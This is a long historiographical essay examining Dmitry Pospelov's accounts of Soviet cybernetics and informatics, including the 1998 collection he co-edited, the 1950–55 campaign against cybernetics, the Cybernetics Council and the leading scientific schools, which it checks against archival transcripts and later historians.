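# Dmitry Pospelov's accounts of the history of AI and informatics in the USSR

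## Pospelov as a historian: the writings and how they were made

Dmitry Aleksandrovich Pospelov (1932–2019) was a Soviet and Russian computer scientist who helped to found artificial intelligence research in the USSR and became the first president of the Soviet Association for AI. In the 1990s he also wrote the history of his field. The field was first called cybernetics, the word the American mathematician Norbert Wiener chose in 1948 for the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Soviet ideologists attacked cybernetics in the early 1950s, but its defenders had won official acceptance for it by the end of the decade. For about twenty years afterwards, much Soviet research on computing was called cybernetics, until "informatics" (информатика) replaced the term in the 1980s. Pospelov lived through most of this as a student, researcher and organiser. His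 fullest account of it is the opening essay of a collection, Поспелов and Фет (1998), *Очерки истории информатики в России*, whose own English title is *Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia*. He edited it with Yakov Fet, with whom he had already written on parallel computing.

Pospelov came from Moscow and studied computational mathematics at Moscow State University. He became a doctor of technical sciences in 1967, according to Math-Net.Ru's *Pospelov, Dmitry Aleksandrovich*, and by 1998 he headed the department for problems of artificial intelligence at the Computing Centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences. In an openly admiring survey of his work, Tarasov (2020), in *Artificial intelligence*, calls him the father of AI in the USSR and Russia. Tarasov credits him with situational control, a method for managing large systems that nobody can fully formalise, and with the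 word "psychonics", which names a programme for building psychological models into artificial systems.

Readers easily confuse Dmitry Pospelov with Germogen Sergeevich Pospelov (1914–1998), an air force engineer and major general who also led Soviet work on AI. Computer-museum.ru's *Germogen Sergeevich Pospelov* presents Germogen as the founder of the Soviet scientific school of artificial intelligence, so such titles do not help distinguish the two. Readers can tell them apart by academy, since Germogen was a full member of the Academy of Sciences, while Dmitry belonged to the Russian Academy of Natural Sciences, a separate body. The reference list of the opening essay cites them next to each other, Germogen for a 1988 book on AI and Dmitry for an article on its history.

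### The historical writings

Dmitry Pospelov's historical writing amounts to a handful of pieces from a single decade.

| Year | Piece | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | "Семинар по психонике" ("The Seminar on Psychonics") | *Новости искусственного интеллекта*, no. 1, pp. 31–36 |
| 1994 | "Новые информационные технологии – это те ключи, которые откроют нам путь в новое общество" ("New Information Technologies Are the Keys That Will Open Our Way to a New Society") | *Новости искусственного интеллекта*, no. 2, pp. 57–76 |
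| 1994 | "История искусственного интеллекта до середины 80-х годов" ("The History of Artificial Intelligence to the Mid-1980s") | *Новости искусственного интеллекта*, no. 4, pp. 74–95 |
| 1995 | "Parallel Computing in Russia", with Fet | Proceedings of a conference on parallel computing in St Petersburg, pp. 464–476 |
| 1998 | "Становление информатики в России" ("The Formation of Informatics in Russia") | The 1998 book, pp. 7–44 |

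Searches by title found no full text online of the psychonics essay or the history of AI, so most readers will encounter Pospelov's work as a historian through the opening essay, the longest of the five.

The journal in the table, whose name means "Artificial Intelligence News", regularly published this kind of writing. In the opening essay, Pospelov cites four other histories from its 1990s issues besides his own three pieces: one on computing machinery, one on the automata theorist Mikhail Tsetlin, one on the cybernetics symposia in Georgia and one on the schools of the control engineer Mikhail Gavrilov. By then the founders of Soviet computing were dying, and their younger colleagues were writing down its history.

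### How the 1998 book came together

The idea for the book came from Modest Haase-Rapoport (1919–1996), a graduate of the Artillery Academy who worked on air defence systems and programming and published one of the first Soviet books on cybernetics in 1961. Over decades he had filled dozens of large-format notebooks with notes on everything related to his field. He invited Pospelov and Fet to work on the book with him. He died before the last stage of the work, and Pospelov and Fet finished the book using his drafts and archive and dedicated it to him.

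To add other people's memories to his own, Haase-Rapoport started a seminar on the history of cybernetics, which met regularly at the Polytechnic Museum in Moscow. (Pospelov also had ties to the museum, which held a symposium with the Russian Association for AI for his 70th birthday, as Andrew (2003) reports in *Symposium honouring D.A. Pospeloc* [sic].) The 1998 book includes a transcript of Haase-Rapoport's remarks at the first session, on 22 December 1983. He had invited mainly people whose names survived on the lists of the first cybernetics seminars. He wanted recollections, including anecdotes, more than papers, and proposed to record everything and leave aside for now whether it could be published. He thought some of it might later go into an official history of cybernetics. For the attacks on cybernetics, he recommended a colleague, Izrail Gutchin, who had once kept a thick book of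 cuttings of all the negative articles.

Memories collected thirty years after the event are often unreliable, and that same transcript contains an apparent contradiction. Haase-Rapoport recalled a 1954 session at an artillery research institute where three people were to speak in favour of cybernetics. He said that one of them, the computing specialist Anatoly Kitov, could not come, but a few sentences later he described Kitov arriving at the session with a long article. He may have misspoken, or the tape, which has gaps, may be damaged there. The history that Haase-Rapoport published in 1989, which Pospelov and Fet reprinted directly after the transcript, does not contain the contradiction and gives the impression that all three men spoke.

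Written records came largely from families. The children of three scientists gave access to their fathers' papers: Alexey Lyapunov, the mathematician who ran the main Moscow seminar on cybernetics; Leonid Kantorovich, the mathematician who won the 1975 Nobel prize in economics; and Igor Poletaev, the military engineer who wrote the first original Russian monograph on cybernetics. Susanna Maschan had long been scientific secretary of the Cybernetics Council, the Academy of Sciences body that coordinated the field from 1959. She supplied previously unknown material about its chairman, Admiral Aksel Berg. The linguist and logician Vladimir Uspensky supplied similar material about the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov.

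The result was a mixed volume of more than 650 pages, printed in Novosibirsk in 1,000 copies with support from the Russian Foundation for Basic Research. The editors timed it for three anniversaries: fifty years since Wiener's *Cybernetics*, forty since its Russian translation and forty since Poletaev's monograph. More than two hundred pages on the early history of Soviet cybernetics follow Pospelov's essay, including transcripts of debates from the 1950s, draft resolutions and minutes of meetings about an institute that never opened. Parts on linguistics, biology, economics and biography come next. A supplement reprints the dictionary entry and the journal article that had denounced cybernetics, so readers can check Pospelov's quotations against the originals. Much of the archival and memoir material had never appeared in print. The editors kept the documents' peculiar spellings, corrected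 obvious misprints without comment and marked their cuts.

The availability of papers shaped what the book covers. Ten of the essays and memoirs have Lyapunov's name in their titles. None has the name of Viktor Glushkov, who founded the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, although the preface lists him among the five outstanding scientists portrayed in the book and Pospelov writes a good deal about him in the essay. Readers can therefore use the documents in the volume to check Pospelov's account of Moscow much more closely than his account of Kyiv. The book also has no part on the computers themselves or on artificial intelligence, Pospelov's own speciality.

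In the preface, Pospelov and Fet acknowledge that they witnessed and took part in the events. They write that they tried to minimise their "inevitable subjective viewpoint" and to leave other people's texts alone. The second aim is easier to check than the first, and the editors did leave one contradiction in place. Pospelov, citing Haase-Rapoport's history, writes that Lyapunov's seminar met 141 times over almost twenty years, until Lyapunov's death in 1973. In the reprint of that history, about two hundred pages later, Haase-Rapoport counts 121 sessions over ten years. Pospelov may have included the seminar that Lyapunov held after moving to Novosibirsk, which would explain the longer period but not why his session count differs from that of the source he cites.

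Pospelov's subjectivity shows in the preface, which opens with a settled story in which cybernetics went through a dramatic struggle, won recognition and then developed so fast in the 1960s that it carried the country to the front rank in the world. He tells the same story in the essay, mostly in the impersonal manner of a scientific survey. He does say "I remember" of one heated university seminar in 1954, when he was about 21, but elsewhere his own part is harder to see. Ten of the 122 numbered entries in the reference list carry his name as author or editor. When he writes that the first monographs on computing systems and parallel computation came out in the USSR long before comparable books abroad, he cites two works. One is his own book from 1972, but only the reference list shows this. The priority claim may still be right, but he is partly judging his own work.

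The editors hoped that another collection would follow, since new material kept arriving. Fet worked on two later books on the subject, neither of which Pospelov edited. *История информатики в России* (Захаров, Подловченко and Фет, 2003) covered the history through scientists and their schools, and *Хрестоматия по истории информатики* (Фет, 2014) was another mixture of essays, memoirs and key articles.

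### One field under several names

Pospelov begins the opening essay with terminology, on which its whole plan depends. The meaning of the word "informatics" had changed within his working life. The 1972 *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* defined it as a discipline that studies the structure and general properties of scientific information and how people create, transform, transmit and use it. In this sense, informatics was close to librarianship, bibliography and document retrieval. Its leading institution was to be the Institute of Scientific Information, which the Academy founded in 1952 and which later became VINITI, the all-Union centre for scientific and technical information.

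In the early 1980s the same word took on a new meaning, close to the French *informatique* and to what Americans call computer science. Pospelov looks up informatics in the 1993 edition of the American *Encyclopedia of Computer Science* and finds only pointers to other entries. The article on "information science" there matches the older Soviet sense of the word. The mathematician Andrey Ershov, whom Pospelov quotes from a 1986 collection, thought the term was entering Russian for the third time. Pospelov describes only two meanings and does not explain what Ershov's other one was.

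The research that came to be called informatics in the 1980s was already decades old. Scientists had first called it cybernetics, and "applied mathematics" later became a rival label for the same area. Pospelov points out that both labels remained in the names of institutions, such as the faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics at Moscow State University, the Institute of Cybernetics in Ukraine, and the Institute of Applied Mathematics in the Russian Academy. He concludes that a history of informatics in the former USSR and present-day Russia must in essence be a history of Soviet cybernetics, and in part one of applied mathematics and computing machinery.

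Pospelov treats cybernetics as the parent of informatics, so his history covers a wide range of subjects. He divides informatics into fourteen areas, and artificial intelligence is only one of them, listed separately from pattern recognition, robots, bionics and neural networks. He also covers machine translation, the collective behaviour of automata, computer analysis of music, the plans to run the whole Soviet economy through computer networks, and quarrels with philosophers. Starting from cybernetics makes the 1950s campaign against it central to his account of the field's origins. In a history of computing machinery alone, the campaign would have been a minor episode, because the critics of cybernetics accepted computers as fast calculators.

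Cybernetics and informatics are less interchangeable than Pospelov makes them sound. By his own account, Soviet cyberneticians had split into two camps. Berg's circle saw cybernetics as a general approach to all of science, based on control, feedback and entropy. The other camp, mostly mathematicians, tied it to computers and worked with algorithms, programs and control systems. Pospelov's fourteen areas look much more like the second camp's version. The Cybernetics Council had sections for medical cybernetics and for cybernetics in transport, but neither subject has its own heading on his list. Pospelov also reports that the scientists who wrote for the 1986 collection *Кибернетика. Становление информатики* held that informatics had already separated from cybernetics and become an independent discipline. Half of that collection's title reappears in the title of his essay.

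The names are confusing in English too. The Russian summary at the front of the book describes the birth of "cybernetics and informatics", while the English one mentions only "computer science". "Russia" in the title includes institutes in Kyiv, Tbilisi, Tallinn, Baku, Minsk and Tashkent, which Pospelov discusses as parts of one Soviet science.

### Where the essay stops

Pospelov ends what he calls the initial stage of informatics in the mid-1970s. He considers cybernetics to have become a respectable discipline by then, and cites as signs of this the two-volume encyclopedia of cybernetics that Glushkov edited in Kyiv in 1974 and a dictionary that followed in 1979. Some of the schools and symposia he describes continue into the early 1980s, however, and the essay's short last chapter covers later developments, including the spread of the term "informatics" and the survival of "cybernetics"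 mainly in the names of older institutes. He refers readers to his two 1994 articles for the period after the mid-1970s.

He closes by explaining that informatics now reaches into every part of life, so any survey of its present state would be fragmentary and reflect its compiler's preferences. He writes that his aim was to retrace the path of the half century since the computer age began. His detailed account covers little more than half of that period, leaving out most of the 1980s, the end of the Soviet Union and the association he presided over. His concern about a compiler's preferences also applies to the years he covers, since he was publishing books on automata and computing systems by the early 1970s and chose which results from that time to call world-class.

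## The attack on cybernetics and its defence, 1950–1955

Pospelov's account of the struggle begins with mathematical logic. In March 1950 *Вопросы философии* ("Questions of Philosophy"), the main Soviet philosophical journal, printed an attack on two translated logic textbooks, one by David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann and one by Alfred Tarski. The attackers held that parts of the theory contradicted materialism. They said they wanted only to remove a reactionary tendency from mathematical logic, not to "liquidate" it. Their main target was the logician Sofya Yanovskaya, who had edited the first book and worked on the second. They accused her of making peace with idealism, the doctrine that mind or form comes before matter, and the charge was as much political as philosophical. She had to justify herself in a letter, which the journal printed straight after the attack.

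The same issue carried an article by M. S. Strogovich, who announced that Stalin had reinstated formal logic and that schools were teaching it again. Pospelov supposes that the editors included it to soften the blow, and he guesses that Stalin had remembered his own seminary lessons. He offers no evidence for either idea.

By then Wiener's *Cybernetics* had been moved, or was being moved, to the спецхран, library stacks that only readers with clearance could use. Pospelov distinguishes this restriction from the ordinary military secrecy that covered the first Soviet monograph on computers. Wiener had argued that the same schemes of control describe animals, complex machines, economies and societies. Soviet philosophers taught that "higher forms" of matter cannot be reduced to "lower" ones, so in Pospelov's view the book was bound to be restricted. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters,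 2012) gives a more complicated sequence, in which research libraries took the book out of ordinary circulation only after the journalist Boris Agapov had mocked Wiener, and American excitement about "thinking machines", in a 1950 article. Pospelov's account of the campaign does not mention Agapov.

The next attack, "Кому служит кибернетика" ("Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?"), appeared in *Вопросы философии* in 1953 under the pseudonym "Материалист" ("Materialist"). Pospelov calls it the "apotheosis" of the offensive. He thinks it doesn't matter who wrote it, or whether the author acted from conviction or on orders, because the article signalled the start of a mass attack. In 1954 the *Concise Philosophical Dictionary* defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" and a form of modern mechanism, the doctrine that living things and societies work like machines.

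The attack had begun earlier. Peters dates an article called "Cybernetics – a 'Science' of Obscurantists" to 1952, and in December of that year a writer in the science magazine *Природа* ("Nature") called cybernetics a pseudoscience that aimed to replace people with machines. Pospelov leaves out the newspapers and popular magazines, which makes the campaign look more like the work of a single philosophical journal than it was.

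### What the critics spared

Pospelov observes that the critics of cybernetics separated the technology from the theory. "Материалист" had no objection to computers as very fast adding machines, which were as useful to a socialist country as any other labour-saving device. He objected when Wiener treated their workings as a key to nature and society. According to Pospelov, critics became alarmed as soon as anyone proposed using the machines to model other processes or manipulate symbols.

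Articles that Pospelov does not discuss support his account. Valery Shilov and Vladimir Kitov (2021), in *Анатолий Иванович Китов*, reprint eight of the hostile texts, including Mikhail Yaroshevsky's 1952 article on "obscurantists". Yaroshevsky wrote that calculating machines had colossal importance for science and that Soviet electronic ones were among the highest achievements in the field. He also insisted that even the most sophisticated machine was simpler than a single-celled organism and did not understand its own calculations. He concluded that cybernetics served capitalists who dreamed of robots to replace strikers and metal monsters to replace pilots who refused to bomb women in rice fields.

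Another critic, the philosopher Bernard Bykhovsky, argued that automation lightened work in the USSR but destroyed jobs under capitalism. As evidence he cited Wiener's warning that a second industrial revolution would leave people of average ability with nothing worth selling, although he condemned Wiener's science in the same article.

Soviet engineers kept building computers throughout the campaign. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had its first machine, the MESM, running in 1951. Isaak Bruk's group followed with the M-1 and M-2 in 1952, and the Strela went into serial production in 1953, the year of the "Материалист" article. Lyapunov taught a programming course at Moscow State University in 1952–53.

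This continuity makes one step in Pospelov's argument doubtful. He writes that after such abuse no patriotic scientist could work on cybernetics, and that all research in the area would have had to stop at once if practical needs, above all defence, had not prevented it. But much of the research that continued was on computers and programming, which the critics had approved. Pospelov calls this work "cybernetics", along with the comparisons between machines, animals and societies that the critics condemned, which makes the whole field seem threatened. The attack actually endangered a narrower range of work, namely models of the nervous system, machine reasoning and a general theory of control.

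### How the reply reached print

Pospelov credits the rescue to Lyapunov, the army officer Anatoly Kitov and the mathematician Sergei Sobolev, who was known for theoretical work connected with the atomic bomb. By his account, they wrote a reply to "Материалист" and took it to the journal that had published him. The editors did not argue, and asked the three men only to get permission from the Central Committee of the Communist Party. Officials in its science department called the initiative timely but wanted support from scientists first. Pospelov explains that senior party officials never acted in their own name and always needed the "opinion" of the masses or of specialists to back them.

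Pospelov did not witness any of this. The sentences he quotes about the editors almost exactly match an interview that Anatoly Kitov gave to the computing magazine *Компьютерра* in 1996, which Shilov and Kitov reprint. The account of the episode therefore relies on one participant's memory more than forty years later, and Pospelov's retelling differs from the interview in places.

Kitov said he had read Wiener in 1952 in the secret library of SKB-245, a design bureau where he inspected new computers for the Ministry of Defence. On Lyapunov's advice he wrote the article in the same library, and Sobolev joined them after they visited him at his dacha. If Kitov remembered correctly, the article grew out of reading Wiener and may have been under way before "Материалист" appeared. This might help explain why the published version does not argue directly with "Материалист". Pospelov's explanation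 is that by 1955 nobody needed to, since the attacks had lost official support.

Kitov also remembered the officials as more decided than Pospelov describes them. He recalled them saying that the attitude to cybernetics had to change but could not change overnight, so a few public lectures should come first. He remembered the lectures lasting a year, while Pospelov writes of about eighteen months.

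Kitov and Lyapunov spoke at academic institutes, universities and military organisations, and colleagues from the Ministry of Defence's computing centre and other military bodies joined in. Their civilian allies included the logician Andrey Markov, several control engineers at the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics, and Leonid Krushinsky, an authority on animal behaviour.

Pospelov himself remembered a heated discussion in 1954, after one of Lyapunov's talks at Moscow State University's seminar on machine mathematics. Philosophers and biologists from the university argued so fiercely that the meeting had to stop for two long breaks, during which the two sides settled some of the objections in private conversation. This memory complicates his own story, because Lyapunov's opponents included biologists as well as philosophers, and at least some of them were open to reason.

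### What the defenders conceded

One of the lectures, on using computers for logic, survives in a transcript that Lyapunov corrected and expanded. He gave it at the Academy's Energy Institute on 24 June 1954. He asked his audience to imagine designing the lift controls for a building like the university's new tower. Each digit in the computer's memory stands for one button, with 1 for pressed and 0 for not pressed. A program runs through every combination, works out which circuits close, and finds any combination that would cause an accident. Lyapunov thought that a machine could in principle also test statements in Euclid's geometry, once somebody had coded the axioms and the elementary steps of reasoning.

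He insisted that none of this was thinking. He said that a lathe does the work of many people making screws by hand, and nobody claims it replaces the brain. When a computer does something sensible, it is because a person has already thought the problem through and written the program.

Lyapunov also made larger concessions to the critics. He rejected all comparison between computers and human society, and he suggested that enemies abroad were deliberately attaching bad philosophy to new sciences so that Soviet scholars would distrust them. "Материалист", he argued, had judged the philosophy correctly but had missed that it was only a misleading signboard, sometimes with valuable science behind it. This let Lyapunov keep what he called the "rational kernel" of cybernetics, which included information theory, the theory of algorithms and the study of control systems, which he thought might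 even help explain the nervous system. Pospelov reports the argument about the programmer but omits the one about foreign enemies, although Поспелов and Фет print the lecture directly after his essay.

Within a year Lyapunov was saying something different. The 1998 book also contains a transcript of the meeting at which the editors of *Вопросы философии* discussed the article. Krayneva and Shilov (2022), in *На фоне советской истории*, date the meeting to May 1955. Lyapunov told the philosophers there that it would be careless to say that a machine could not perform creative acts. He said that a machine given Euclid's axioms and allowed to vary them might arrive at non-Euclidean geometry. He warned that if Soviet authors ruled this out on ideological grounds and somebody then did it, people would say that their ideology was worthless. He still held that the achievement would belong to a human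 being. Either his view had changed since the previous summer or he had been more guarded then. Pospelov's essay does not mention the difference.

Pospelov describes the editors' discussion as mainly positive and friendly, and the transcript supports this, though it also shows the philosophers bargaining over wording. The draft referred to a "radical, qualitative difference" between thought and computation, but ultimately attributed it to the enormous difference in the number of elements. Two of the philosophers present, Ernst Kolman and Mark Rosental, objected to that explanation. The sentence Pospelov quotes from the printed article keeps the "qualitative difference" but omits the explanation. He treats the sentence as the authors' precaution against new charges of mechanism, but the transcript shows that the philosophers helped to shape it.

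Rosental closed the discussion by accepting the article. He was one of the two editors of the dictionary that had called cybernetics a pseudoscience the year before.

The article appeared in the journal's fourth issue of 1955, alongside Kolman's "Что такое кибернетика" ("What Is Cybernetics"). Pospelov values Kolman's piece because it was written in a style familiar to philosophers, and so won over the people who would pass ideological judgement. He introduces Kolman only as a Czech philosopher then living in the USSR. A footnote elsewhere in the book records that in the 1930s Kolman had made political and ideological accusations against leading scientists, including the physicist Lev Landau.

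Later in 1955 the dictionary's publishers reprinted the same edition without the entry on cybernetics. Krayneva and Shilov found that the publishers approved the new printing for press on 11 October. Pospelov took the removal as confirmation that the struggle was essentially over.

### Philosophers as persecutors

Pospelov blames a "conservative philosophical elite" for the attack on cybernetics. Krushanov (2021) disputes this in *К истории кибернетики в СССР*. He works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences, so he is defending his own profession. He argues that nobody could order a national campaign after Stalin's death in March 1953, because the leaders were fighting for power. He thinks it likely that the "Материалист" article was the idea of Fyodor Konstantinov, who had taken over the journal in 1952 and needed to mark his arrival with an ideological gesture.

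This may explain why no larger purge followed. It does little to clear the philosophers of blame, since the editor of their own journal would still be responsible, and it cannot explain the attacks that appeared while Stalin was alive.

Krushanov repeats a story that an engineer wrote the dictionary entry. He takes it from a 2016 book by Vasily Pikhorovich, who had heard it from "reliable sources" wishing to remain unknown. They named the engineer as E. A. Shkaraba, a deputy of the computer designer Lebedev, and said she had suggested that Lebedev sign the entry. Pikhorovich does not vouch for the story. Krushanov qualifies it with an "if", but goes on to speculate that Lebedev disliked foreign borrowings, and concludes that philosophers have nothing to apologise for.

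An anonymous, third-hand story cannot support that conclusion, though computer designers did share some of the critics' opinions. Krayneva and Shilov quote a 1952 report in which Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh called comparisons between computers and the brain "completely absurd". But even if an engineer wrote the entry, Rosental and his co-editor Pavel Yudin chose to print it. Bykhovsky signed one of his attacks as a doctor of philosophical sciences. And in 1957 Kolman, himself a philosopher, said that computer specialists still doubted cybernetics because philosophers had intimidated them.

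Krushanov is more convincing about the later period, when philosophers worked closely with Berg and wrote seriously about information and control. He does not use the 1955 transcript, which would have supported his case better than the anonymous story does.

Other historians describe a smaller campaign. Krayneva and Shilov write that the authorities never officially declared it. They count about ten hostile articles in the Soviet press between 1952 and 1955, by party philosophers, journalists and members of the security services. Peters found no direct evidence that Stalin took part. He cites the historian Slava Gerovitch, who concluded that Stalin's hostility had nothing to do with "any essential features of cybernetics itself". Peters sees the attacks as routine anti-American polemic, and repeats the Soviet writer Ilia Novik's remark that cybernetics emerged as a "normal pseudo-science",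 which critics berated with some indifference and even fatigue.

Peters also writes that the campaign went on more or less unabated through the 1950s, but that is hard to reconcile with the dictionary's retreat in 1955. Krayneva and Shilov's shorter span fits the evidence better.

### The case of Dmitry Panov

Pospelov does not name most of the opponents of cybernetics, but he singles out Dmitry Panov, a mathematician who edited the abstracts journal *Математика*. The journal's instructions required neutral summaries of foreign work. Pospelov writes that its abstracts on cybernetics were as hostile as the dictionary, and that Panov "apparently" put ideology above the rules.

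Krayneva and Shilov looked for these abstracts for their biography of Panov and found only a couple by Gelly Povarov and one signed with initials. Povarov later edited the Russian translation of Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Pospelov mentions him as its editor and as a specialist in the logic of circuits, but does not connect him to the abstracts.

Pospelov may have taken the charge from Lyapunov, who complained at the May 1955 meeting that the journal had printed a great many unfair remarks about Wiener and that Panov had edited the latest issue. Lyapunov's complaint deserves some weight because it dates from the time, especially as the examples that Krayneva and Shilov cite all come from 1954. Panov was certainly unsympathetic to cybernetics. In 1952 he had cut what he called dubious analogies between machines and people from a translated book on computers.

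But he kept to this view after it had stopped being useful. In December 1956, when cybernetics was becoming fashionable, he and a colleague wrote to Peking University that what people called cybernetics was not a scientific field. He was also an early champion of digital computers and ran some of the first Soviet work on machine translation. The evidence shows that he was a stubborn sceptic and gives little support to Pospelov's picture of him as an editor enforcing ideology.

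### Would ideology have won without the military?

Pospelov concludes that without the "active offensive position" of the military and the support of members of the Academy of Sciences, ideology would have held informatics back for many decades, as it did genetics.

Pospelov's claim that the officers were important is well supported. They had a head start because people in secret institutions could read Wiener in the closed stacks when most scientists could not. Krushanov, who disagrees with Pospelov about the philosophers, makes the same point about access. Pospelov adds that military men wrote all the first openly published Soviet books on cybernetics, computers and programming in the later 1950s.

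National defence also gave the scientists arguments that philosophers found hard to resist. At the May 1955 meeting, Lyapunov complained that the journal had just dismissed work on game theory, the mathematics of conflict between opponents, as worthless. He explained that game theory could help missiles get past an enemy's defences. Kolman still disliked the theory's economics but agreed that it might have military uses, and the journal's editor, Mikhail Kammari, suggested saying so in an article.

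The claim of "many decades" is much harder to defend. In genetics, Trofim Lysenko's followers drove out the established science, and Stalin intervened personally. The campaign against cybernetics consisted of about ten articles and a dictionary entry, and the critics wanted more computers. Pospelov himself notes that by 1955 Stalin's methods of running science had become unpopular and much of the technical intelligentsia supported cybernetics. The officers and academicians probably got the condemned parts of the field accepted some years sooner, but the campaign looks too small and short to have blocked computing for a generation.

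Pospelov's argument also leaves out the harm done by the secrecy that had given the officers their advantage. In August 1951 the engineer E. Obodan, who ran a calculating laboratory for the shipbuilding industry in Leningrad, argued in the newspaper *Известия* for more mechanised calculation. He did not mention the electronic computers being built in Moscow and Kyiv, evidently because he had never heard of them. Krayneva and Shilov report that Panov and the mathematician Mikhail Lavrentyev complained to the Central Committee that foreign readers would think the country ten years behind, and that the minister responsible for building computers then secured a ban on mentioning them in the press without his approval. The Academy had to fight until the end of 1954 to get the ban partly lifted.

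## Institutions, leading figures and the lost technical lead

After the articles of 1955 made cybernetics acceptable, the split between the mathematicians and those who saw it as an approach to all of science became open. Pospelov treats this disagreement as central to the years that followed. The mathematicians feared that a loose definition would attract people with no mathematical training. The preface to the first volume of Lyapunov's series *Проблемы кибернетики* ("Problems of Cybernetics"), in 1958, called cybernetics mathematical in its methods. Their opponents, mostly from the humanities according to Pospelov, expected biology, chemistry and engineering to exchange models through cybernetics and form a single picture of the world.

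Pospelov writes that the two camps coexisted in "armed confrontation", and that similar quarrels broke out in the United States, Britain and France. In 1962 the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn suggested two entries for an international glossary of information processing, "Cybernetics active" and "Cybernetics talkative". Pospelov presumes that Dorodnitsyn did not count himself among the talkers.

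Kolmogorov does not fit into either camp. In January 1957 three younger colleagues wrote eight theses on cybernetics for him, treating information as a basic notion that needs no definition. He replied on 20 January with his own theses, in which he defined it. The state of an object, such as a book or a chromosome, carries information only if its possible states correspond in a fixed way to either the facts they report or the actions they trigger. If the correspondence is probabilistic, two messages *b* and *b′* carry the same information when every possible fact *a* is as likely given one as given the other, or *p*(*a*|*b*) = *p′*(*a*|*b′*). Cybernetics would study how machines and organisms store, transmit and process information, whatever it is about.

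Kolmogorov thought it was a stretch to call cybernetics a part of mathematics. He compared it to probability theory, which mathematicians can treat as a chapter of measure theory but which really deals with chance in the world. Pospelov reports this view correctly. He also says Kolmogorov insisted that cybernetics keep the topics that only biology, physiology and psychology could yet describe, but the theses that Pospelov and Fet print do not contain this demand. Kolmogorov wanted a narrower subject than Wiener's, and on the question of boundaries he was closer to the mathematicians than Pospelov suggests. He left out game theory and most of classical control theory. He thought a general "science of control and communication" was too broad to justify special institutes or common training programmes, but wrote that his own version could justify them.

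### The missing institute

Pospelov blames the split for the failure to create a central institute. At the end of 1958 the authorities allowed Aksel Berg, who had been deputy minister of defence for radio-electronics until the previous year, to prepare the case for one. Berg consulted Lyapunov, Kantorovich, Markov and Glushkov, and they could not agree on its research or its staff. In Pospelov's account, Berg then had the idea of starting with a simpler body, a council that would coordinate research, do some of its own and later grow into an institute. On 10 April 1959 the Academy's governing Presidium heard his report and voted unanimously to create the Cybernetics Council.

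The idea was already under discussion on 17 February 1957, when twenty people met at Lyapunov's flat. Uspensky took notes, which he showed to nobody for forty years. Lyapunov said that a special institution was unrealistic and that they needed a coordinating commission. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky proposed asking the Presidium for a five-member commission with no separate funding. He wanted the Presidium involved as little as possible, to keep the bureaucracy out. Berg was not on Uspensky's list of those present, so his achievement was getting a version of this plan through the Academy two years later.

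The twelve specialists who prepared Berg's report came from both camps. They defined cybernetics in a way that suited both, as the theoretical basis for studying control processes and the structure of control systems. This gave the mathematicians an abstract theory and left everyone else free to apply it to their own subjects. At the "macro" level, a researcher treats the controlled object as a black box and learns about it only from its responses, while at the "micro" level the researcher examines its parts and the links between them. The specialists also drew up tables showing how the same problems appear in physics, engineering, biology, linguistics and economics.

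Markov revived the plan for an institute at a meeting on 25 June 1960. Pospelov writes that the participants again defended cybernetics as a purely mathematical science, consisting entirely of using computers for non-numerical problems. But the minutes in the 1998 book record nobody defending this definition, and Lyapunov's plan included sections for mathematical biology, economics and sociology. The participants argued mainly over whether semiotics, the study of signs, belonged inside cybernetics. Pospelov also stresses that nobody from technical cybernetics took part, but his list of participants omits the military engineer Poletaev, who attended and spoke.

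The meeting agreed unanimously that the country needed an institute and asked Berg to press for it. By Pospelov's account, Berg declined because he thought the Council could grow into one. On 1 September 1961 the Presidium nevertheless approved a list of new institutions that included an Institute of Cybernetics in Noginsk, near Moscow, planned for 1963–65. The institute was to have 300 staff, 100 of them scientists. In October an official asked Lyapunov who would be responsible for building it.

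Pospelov does not mention the Noginsk plan, which weakens his explanation. The split may have stopped an institute in 1959, but the Academy approved one in 1961 while the disagreement continued. The documents contain no explanation of why it never opened. The plan may have lost its main advocate when Lyapunov moved to Novosibirsk in 1962. Despite the quarrel over definitions, other republics founded institutes of cybernetics in Tbilisi and Tallinn in 1960, Kyiv in 1962, and later Baku, Minsk and Tashkent.

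### The Cybernetics Council's growth

The Council had no paid staff until 1961, when Berg obtained three posts. It later grew to the size of a small institute. Amirdjanov, Gurevich, Kostyuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of the Scientific Council "Cybernetics"*, count about sixteen sections that involved thousands of specialists. They also describe the Council as a research institute from the start, but it had no paid researchers in its first two years, so the institute can have been little more than an intention then.

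Pospelov illustrates the expansion with a table that Berg presented at the Council's jubilee session, showing the position at the end of 1967.

| | 1962 | 1963 | 1964–65 | 1966 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics in the plan | 170 | 231 | 374 | 428 | 516 |
| Research organisations | 29 | 61 | 96 | 133 | 184 |
| Ministries and agencies | 14 | 19 | 22 | 27 | 44 |

The number of topics grew about two and a half times between 1962 and 1966. Berg said that the volume of work had tripled since 1962, but that is true only if the table's last column is included, which runs to 1970 and so covers research that nobody had yet done. The table also counts planned projects regardless of size and doesn't show how many succeeded. Some of the growth may have come from organisations registering work they were already doing. The figures are good evidence of the Council's reach, but Pospelov offers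 them as a sign of the field's achievements without discussing these limits.

### The schools and their leaders

Pospelov discusses the results of five scientific schools. He thinks a school arose wherever a leader could draw colleagues into unexplored fields. He regards Lyapunov's school as more of a broad movement. Lyapunov's operator method of 1952–53 let programmers describe a program in large blocks instead of single machine instructions. This made it possible to study the structure of programs in general, and his students soon wrote "programming programs", early compilers that produced the detailed code automatically.

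Mikhail Gavrilov's school, the oldest of the five, applied logic to the design of relay circuits and other control devices. Pospelov credits its members with creating the first systems for designing such devices by computer in the 1970s. Oleg Lupanov and Sergei Yablonsky worked on the theory, including estimates of how complex a circuit must be to do a given job. In Kyiv, Glushkov's group developed an algebraic theory of automata (abstract machines that move between states) and built high-level programming languages into its computers' hardware. Mikhail Tsetlin and Mikhail Bongard brought mathematicians, physiologists and engineers together to model vision, tissue growth and the collective behaviour of simple automata.

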